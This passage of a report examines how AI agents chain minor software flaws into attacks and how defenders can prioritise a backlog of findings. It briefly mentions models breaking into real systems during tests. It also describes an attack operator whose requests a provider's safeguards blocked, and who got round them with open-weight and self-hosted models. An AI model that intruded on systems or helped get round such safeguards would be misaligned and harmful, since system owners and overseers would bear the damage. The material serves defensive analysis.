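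Google also saw attackers use open-source agents built for legitimate security testing. One group used one during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, and another used one to scan organisations across Asia from late August to early October. Agents that run without restrictions leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

### No confirmed chain of minor flaws

Investigators did not confirm that AI had combined low-rated flaws in any of these attacks. The wp2shell attacks come closest in one respect, because AI had built that chain and its SQL injection was officially rated medium, but the model was working for a security researcher and the attackers came later. The PaperCut agents attacked real victims with a chain, but its two flaws were rated high and critical. Intrusions can also happen without an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity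 incidents* (September 2026) describes models breaking into real systems during tests.

The simplest explanation is that attackers have had little reason to try. The PaperCut agents used two serious flaws that had been public for only a few days to reach 78 organisations in the first hour of their campaign. Searching a target for several minor flaws and testing how they combine would have taken longer and produced fewer victims. That approach makes more sense against a well-defended organisation that has already fixed its serious flaws, and an attacker who goes to that trouble is also likely to take more care to avoid being caught.

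Investigators could also have missed such an attack. Unit 42, Blackpoint Cyber and Google all learned how the agents worked because somebody had left a server open, so the best evidence comes from careless attackers. Investigators may be able to tell from a victim's machine which flaws an attacker used, but usually not whether a person or a model worked out how to combine them. A flaw that only leaks an address may leave no trace. The lack of a confirmed case therefore shows only that such attacks are not yet both common and easy to notice.

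### When a rumour is enough

Attackers may not need a patch to find a flaw. In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that his agents could locate a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that he could have been exploiting it well before the public patch.

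A rumour of a flaw removes much of the uncertainty from a search. Someone searching a large program normally does not know whether it contains a flaw, and has to decide when to give up. Kues dealt with this by guessing that WordPress contained a serious flaw and telling his model that it did. A true rumour gives the same reason to keep searching, and also hints at where to look. It could also shorten the search for a chain of flaws if it revealed one of them and left the agent to find the rest.

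This was one developer's experience, not an attack or a controlled test, and an expert may learn more from a vague hint than most attackers would. It still raises a problem for open-source projects, where several people often discuss a flaw privately while they prepare a fix. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Schneier also quotes, said that discovery at this speed seems incompatible with such embargoes. A hint is more likely to get out when more people know that a fix is coming.

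### Open-weight models

Many of the strongest chains in the earlier cases came from Mythos Preview, which few people could access, so attackers have had to use other models. The operator Unit 42 observed also tried Western models, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and OpenAI disabled an account it believes was connected to the campaign. Such controls do not stop every attacker, since exploit_agent was connected to several leading models as well as to models running on the operator's own machines.

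Both the PaperCut attacker and the operator in Unit 42's account relied on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request or close an account. The operator in Unit 42's account instead used DeepSeek's online service, which apparently did not stop the attacks.

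Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by an estimated six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open-weight model of similar ability would have been due in October or November 2026. A match for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which built the WordPress chain in July, would follow in January or February 2027. These dates are rough, because the overall gap in cybersecurity may not hold for a skill as specific as combining flaws.

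## What chaining changes for a backlog of low-rated flaws

No investigator has yet confirmed an attack in which AI combined several minor flaws. But the FreeBSD chain that Anthropic published in June combined two flaws with low to medium scores to take full control of a machine. Organisations with long lists of such flaws therefore have to decide whether to treat them differently. They can't treat every flaw on the list as urgent, because the flaws are there for lack of time to fix them.

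### Why teams leave minor flaws unfixed

Splunk's *What is EPSS?* cites research that businesses and technology vendors fix only 5–20% of vulnerabilities. They fall behind even on flaws that attackers are already using, which CISA lists in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose to 43 days.

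Teams that must fix the most severe flaws first run out of time before they reach the minor ones. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, fixing every CVE scored 7.0 or higher can mean acting on more than half of all published CVEs. A team that has that mix of flaws but can fix only a fifth of them would never reach the medium ones.

Most flaws also never seem to attract attackers. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) followed about 38,000 flaws published between March and December 2025. Thirty days after publication, 92 of them were on CISA's list, and CISA added another 40 over the next 180 days, for a total of 132, or about 0.3%. But CISA's list is selective. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) mentions evidence of attackers exploiting around 12,000 flaws every month, which is about 4% of the 318,000 CVEs published by June 2026.

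Attackers favour flaws with very high scores. Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts for the first quarter of 2026 imply that flaws scoring 9.8 or more were about seven times as likely as the rest to appear later on CISA's list, though this is based on only 11 listings. Six of the 11 had lower scores or no usable score, as did 31 of the 40 later listings from 2025. Many of these flaws may still have had high ratings, so the counts are not evidence that attackers often use minor flaws.

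### How FIRST scores a chain

CVSS normally gives each flaw its own score, but FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how to score a chain. In its example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with limited effect if a user takes some action. A second, local flaw lets anyone with an ordinary account take over the machine. The combined score uses the attack conditions of the remote flaw and the damage from the local one, because the remote flaw gives the attacker the access that the local one requires.

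The guide tells analysts to list each flaw's own score next to the combined one. WPScan did not do this for WordPress's batch flaw, so a reader of the official record can't tell how much that flaw contributes to the combined score of 9.8.

Functional gadgets are harder to include, since a feature that works as intended has no score. In the FreePBX chain described earlier, an analyst can count the task scheduler's effect as damage from the SQL injection only if they know about the scheduler. Otherwise, they will record only the change to the database.

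FIRST also lets analysts name types of flaw that often combine with the one they are scoring, which warns readers without giving attackers a plan. But Wang and colleagues, who built ChainAgent, found no fixed pairs of types in real chains, so such a warning can only be a rough guide.

### Forecasts, lists and decision trees

Security teams use several other methods to decide what to fix. Each adds something that CVSS lacks, but all normally assess one flaw at a time.

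| Method | What it captures | What it can miss about a chain |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How easily an attacker can use a flaw, and the damage | Other flaws on the same system |
| EPSS | The chance of exploitation within 30 days | Chains nobody has used yet, and the damage they would do |
| CISA's list (KEV) | Known exploitation | Any chain that attackers have not yet used |
| SSVC | Exploitation so far, degree of control, exposure and importance to the organisation | Control that an attacker gains only by combining flaws |

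The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that FIRST oversees. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include a flaw's age, its vendor, the wording of its description, online mentions and published exploit code. A minor flaw's score may therefore rise after attackers start using it in a chain, but the model has little evidence to use before then. *FORGE* (2026) adds that EPSS counts exploit code as evidence without checking that it works, and cites a finding that scores are often low or missing when severe flaws enter CISA's list.

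Martinuz and Ceravolo compared EPSS with CVSS by assuming a team could examine only 5% of new flaws, 30 days after publication. Of the 40 flaws from 2025 that CISA later listed, EPSS caught 16 and CVSS five, while a random choice would have caught about two. Twenty-one were on neither list. For early 2026, CVSS caught four of 11 and EPSS three, but a different way of breaking ties could have reversed that order. Ties mattered because so many flaws share a CVSS score of 9.8. In the 2025 group, flaws with that score took 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, and the score gave no reason to choose them over other flaws rated 9.8 that were left out.

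All the EPSS scores in this test came from version 4 of the model. Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, which helps build the model, reports that version 5 ranks exploited flaws 23% better than version 4.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes the usual questions: whether attackers are using the flaw, whether it gives partial or total control, how exposed the system is, and how much the organisation depends on it. SSVC considers more context than the other methods. But a flaw that leaks one memory address still counts as giving partial control, even if exploiting another flaw on the same machine requires exactly that address.

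EPSS and CISA's list also cover only flaws with CVE numbers, so they leave out mistakes in a company's own private code and insecure settings without a CVE number.

### New federal deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced the US government's patching rules for civilian federal agencies on 10 June 2026. Agencies must start meeting its deadlines on 7 December. How urgently they must patch a flaw now depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploiting it, and whether exploiting it gives total control.

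There are 16 combinations of answers. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives examples of the deadlines that follow.

| Deadline | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | A listed flaw that gives total control |
| 3 days | An unlisted flaw on an exposed system that gives total control and that attackers can automate |
| 14 days | A listed flaw on an internal system that gives partial control and that attackers cannot automate |
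| 60 days | An unlisted flaw on an internal system that gives partial control and that attackers can automate |
| Next system upgrade | A flaw for which all four answers are no |

The previous rules had no category for flaws that could wait. At one large agency, CISA found that 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than the 1% figure suggests. He said on LinkedIn that he doubts more than a hundred agencies can meet them, CyberScoop reports.

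CISA answers three of the questions once for each CVE, so those answers can't reflect which other flaws a particular agency has that an attacker could chain with it. An address leak on an internal machine could easily get four "no" answers and wait for the next upgrade, along with the flaw that needs the address. In a milder version of this problem, CISA set different deadlines for two flaws that the WordPress chain needed together.

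FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, goes further. Its *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) says that providers should consider "proximate vulnerabilities", meaning how a new flaw interacts with those they have already found, including ones they have partly or fully mitigated. Unless they have evidence to the contrary, providers must also assume that attackers can automate exploitation. These rules also become mandatory on 7 December, with a grace period until March 2027, but considering proximate vulnerabilities is only a recommendation, and the document gives no method for doing it.

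FedRAMP still expects some flaws to stay unfixed. If a provider will not fully mitigate or fix a flaw within 192 days, it must classify the flaw as "accepted" and explain why. FedRAMP advises most agencies to review accepted flaws only if they are rated above the second of five impact levels. A provider that has rated each flaw in a chain as minor could therefore leave the whole chain unfixed without an agency reviewing it.

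### Why cheaper chains change the risk

The argument for treating minor flaws differently is that a flaw's risk depends more than it used to on what an attacker can combine it with. Arguably, chains used to be rare partly because few people could build them. Agents now do some of that work for much less money.

Chains seem to be a minority of known web attacks, making up about 5% of the public exploit scripts and templates that Wang and colleagues examined. A shortage of experts is only one possible reason. Attackers don't need a chain when a single serious flaw lets them in, and people who publish exploits may prefer simple ones.

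The evidence that agents lower the cost of chaining flaws is stronger. Mythos Preview built a two-flaw Linux exploit for under $2,000, and Kues's WordPress chain used about $25 of a subscription. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to reports that such models can cut the work of finding flaws and writing exploits from months to hours. The dollar figures mostly leave out failed searches and the time of the experts who set up the work, so the true saving is smaller than they suggest.

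A simple inequality shows why the saving matters. A search for a chain is worth an attacker's money when

p × V > C

where p is the chance that the search succeeds, V is what a successful attack is worth, and C is the cost of searching. Suppose a break-in is worth $100,000. If a search costs $20,000, the attacker needs a better than 20% chance of success. If it costs $1,000, anything above 1% will do. These amounts are invented, but any large fall in cost makes long shots worth trying.

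Attackers will still take the easiest way in, so the conclusion about risk applies mainly to organisations that have already dealt with their serious flaws. For them, chains of minor flaws may be among the easiest routes left. An organisation that still has critical flaws exposed to the internet has little to gain from studying such chains.

The main objection is that most minor flaws can't be combined into a useful exploit. FedRAMP's rules make a similar point about flaws in general: most of those found by scanners are unlikely to be exploitable because an attacker would need an unrealistic set of circumstances. This is a good reason not to raise every rating, but a team still has to work out which of its flaws are the exceptions.

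### A backlog of 1,000 findings

An organisation with 1,000 unfixed findings has 499,500 possible pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2) and about 166 million possible groups of three. An agent that spent one minute on each combination would need almost a year for the pairs and more than 300 years for the groups of three.

Preconditions rule out nearly all pairs of findings, because two findings can form a link only if one gives the attacker something that the other requires. Since order matters, a backlog of 1,000 findings has 999,000 possible links before any are ruled out. The numbers below are invented and assume that the findings are spread evenly.

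| What the team checks | Possible links left |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 999,000 |
| 300 findings give something reusable, and 200 require something an attacker would have to obtain | About 60,000 |
| Both findings are on the same one of 20 separate systems | About 3,000 |
| One finding gives the kind of thing the other requires, such as a password or a file (1 in 10) | About 300 |

Only 300 links remain, 0.03% of those possible, which is few enough for agents or people to examine individually. The number of chains of three findings falls even more. If 30% of the links lead to a finding that gives something reusable, and each such finding has one onward link on average, about 90 such chains are left (300 × 0.3 × 1).

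The objection about useless flaws holds up well here. If 60 findings both give and require something, 440 of the 1,000 could link to another finding on the list, and the other 560 could not. Many of the 300 candidates will also fail on closer inspection, for example because a leaked password no longer works.

The filter can also remove real links. Staff reuse passwords, so a credential from one system may open another. Credentials are the most common connection between flaws in the chains Wang and colleagues studied. The list also omits functional gadgets and flaws that nobody has found. ChainAgent recovered far fewer links when its developers made it list flaws before planning any chains than when it could go back to the code for a missing piece.

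### Six findings, rated again

A fictional ferry company has the six findings below. Its reporting tool is a functional gadget. Anyone with the tool's password can download the customer database over the internet, as managers do when they work from home.

| Finding | Old rating | Requires | Gives | Reachable from the internet | Chains | New priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error page names staff accounts | Low | Internet access | Usernames | Yes | 2 | Later |
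| Timetable files contain hidden usernames | Low | Internet access | Usernames | Yes | 2 | Later |
| Staff login allows unlimited password guesses | Medium | A username | A staff account with a weak password | Yes | 4 | First |
| Settings page shows the reporting tool's password | Medium | A staff account | That password | After login | 2 | Next |
| Invoice page shows every invoice to all staff | Medium | A staff account | Customers' addresses and purchases | After login | 2 | Next |
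| Ticket printer crashes on a faulty file | Medium | Access to a separate printer network | A stopped printer | No | 0 | Unchanged |

An attacker can get usernames in two ways and, once logged in, can steal customers' data in two ways. That makes four chains, all of which go through the staff login. If the company limits password guesses, that one repair breaks all four. If it fixes the error page instead, two chains remain because the attacker can still get usernames from the timetable files.

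The login and printer flaws both have medium CVSS ratings, so the ratings give the company no reason to fix the login first. To see how the flaws differ, the company has to write down what an attacker needs to exploit each one and what the attacker gains by doing so.

A limit on password guesses mainly slows attackers down, and an attacker who tries a few common passwords on many accounts may still get in. A second login factor would be a stronger barrier, but the settings page would still be unsafe because a dishonest employee already has an account. The company should therefore fix the settings and invoice pages right after the login.

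The number of chains also includes only those the company has found so far. One chain that reaches the ferry's control systems would matter more than four that reach old invoices.

### Fixing more and fixing faster

Fixing everything is most realistic for software that someone else maintains, because a vendor's update often fixes minor flaws along with serious ones, and the customer doesn't have to know which of them could combine. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends that organisations "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. For its own code, an organisation has to write and test every fix. Clearing the whole backlog also doesn't fix the flaws the team hasn't found.

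Faster patching helps most when attackers learn about a flaw from the patch. The first reported attacks on WordPress began about 90 minutes after the update, and Wordfence partly credited the forced updates for the lack of a surge in compromised sites. Faster patching helps less with a backlog, because those flaws have already gone unpatched for months and no new announcement makes them urgent.

Cloudflare argues against relying on fast patching. Security teams have told the company that they now aim to have a patch running within two hours of a CVE's release. Regression tests check that a change has not broken anything else, and an organisation whose tests take a day can meet that target only by skipping them. Cloudflare warns that the bugs this lets through tend to be worse than the ones the patch was meant to fix.

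Cloudflare's own experience with patches written by a model supports the warning. A few of them fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on. Cloudflare doesn't give the number of patches or describe the damage, so its account is a reason to keep testing but doesn't show how often models make such mistakes. WordPress's experience is a reminder that a well-tested patch is still worth installing quickly.

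### Having agents test the backlog

An organisation can also have agents look for chains in its own backlog. Unlike most attackers, it has the private source code, the real settings and an inventory of machines. It can start with the few hundred links that pass a check of preconditions, then compare each new finding with those links instead of repeating the whole search.

Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) advises companies that don't run such models on their own code to assume that someone else is. That is most plausible for open-source code, which anyone can download.

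The NCSC is more cautious. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that it wants organisations to consider the security, legal, operational and staffing risks before they use AI this way, and to ask whether AI is the best tool for their aim. An organisation that can't fix the flaws it already knows about gains little from a longer list. Testing combinations helps it more if the results show which known flaws to fix first, such as the ferry company's login.

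### Limiting how far an attacker can get

Cloudflare would rather make flaws harder to exploit before anyone patches them. It recommends defences that stop an attack before it reaches the application, barriers between parts of a system, and the ability to install a fix everywhere at once. A patch removes one link from a chain, while a barrier adds a precondition to every flaw behind it, including undiscovered ones.

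Cloudflare gives an example from its own network, where every request to an internal tool must pass an identity check. An engineer released a tool with the wrong settings, but the exposure stopped at that tool. On a network without checks between neighbouring machines, it would have spread to everything on the same segment. The incident was an accident, so it did not test the barriers against a determined attacker.

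Cloudflare sells defences of this kind. It says it built its architecture almost entirely from its own products, and it gives no measurements comparing that architecture with faster patching. But government agencies with nothing to sell give similar advice. The NCSC says that patching alone won't solve the deeper problems and recommends memory-safe designs and containment. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends segmenting networks and removing unused programs and accounts, as well as patching often.

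Barriers such as web application firewalls also have limits. Cloudflare acknowledges that a model can keep rewriting a blocked attack until something gets through. The company's answer is to define valid requests and reject everything else, which it says "neutralizes" the advantage of producing thousands of variants. That claim is too strong, because a functional gadget responds to valid requests. For example, the filter would accept the ordinary requests of someone who logged in to the ferry company's reporting tool with a stolen password.

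Under the new federal rules, FedRAMP no longer counts a flaw as reachable from the internet once a filter stops the input that triggers it. In some cases, it accepts such mitigation in place of a full repair (FedRAMP, 2026). This saves time, but the flaw becomes usable again if an attacker gets past the filter. A team that relies on a filter should keep the flaw on its list and record getting past the filter as a precondition for exploiting it.

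### Proving that a finding belongs to a chain

The best proof that a chain works is a run of the whole chain on an unmodified copy of the system with the organisation's real settings. The run should start with only what a real attacker could have and end in the harm that the report describes. These conditions guard against agents that edit the code or invent a convenient precondition.

A successful run still doesn't show that each finding in it is necessary. To test that, the team can fix only one finding and run the chain again. If the attack now fails, the chain depended on that finding. The team should then let the agent look for a way round the fix, since an attacker would do the same. The first leak in Anthropic's three-flaw Linux chain, for example, was necessary to that chain but replaceable.

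Proving each link separately is weaker evidence than demonstrating the whole chain. In Anthropic's Windows test, Opus 4.8 obtained both a memory primitive and the leak it needed but couldn't combine them. Still, if a repair takes ten minutes and a full demonstration takes a day, it makes sense for a team to repair the flaw once the chain looks plausible.

Proving that a finding belongs to no chain is much harder, because the missing partner may be a flaw that nobody has found. A team can sometimes get close by showing that the flawed code never runs. In an example from FIRST's guide, a product includes a faulty library but never calls the faulty function, so the flaw's severity for that product is 0. A finding is also a poor candidate for a chain if it gives attackers only what they already have, such as a username that appears on the company's contact page.

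Such conclusions are valid only until something changes. WordPress 6.8 introduced the SQL injection used in the WordPress chain, and version 6.9 introduced the batch flaw that made it reachable. An analyst reviewing 6.8 could have correctly judged that visitors had no way to reach the injection in a standard installation, but that was no longer true in 6.9.

### When a model finds nothing

A failed search by a model does not show that a finding is safe. How much it should reassure anyone depends on how often the search would have found a chain that was there. If π is the chance beforehand that the finding belongs to a working chain, and s is the chance that the search would find such a chain, the chance that remains after a failed search is:

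π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

Suppose a low-rated flaw starts with a 10% chance of being part of a working exploit chain, and the chain needs one partner that is not yet on the list. ChainAgent's best run with DeepSeek found 42% of the relevant components in its test. If an agent is equally likely to find this partner and always recognizes the link when it does, a failed search lowers the chance only to about 6%. If the chain needs two unknown partners and the agent has to find each independently, the chance stays above 8%.

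A failed search is stronger evidence that no partner exists if several different models took part. ChainAgent's three main runs together found 76% of the known components. At that rate, a failed search for one partner would lower the chance that it exists from 10% to under 3%. The real drop is probably smaller, because the list of known components came partly from those same runs.

An agent can also fail to find a chain for reasons unrelated to the code. It may have refused part of the task, lacked a tool or examined only a small part of the program. A team can check for this by planting a chain it already understands in a copy of the system. If the agent misses the planted chain, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist.

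Teams should keep a record of each failed search, including the model and tools used, the software version, and the parts of the code the agent examined. They can then repeat the search when a stronger model comes out or when someone finds a flaw that supplies a missing precondition.
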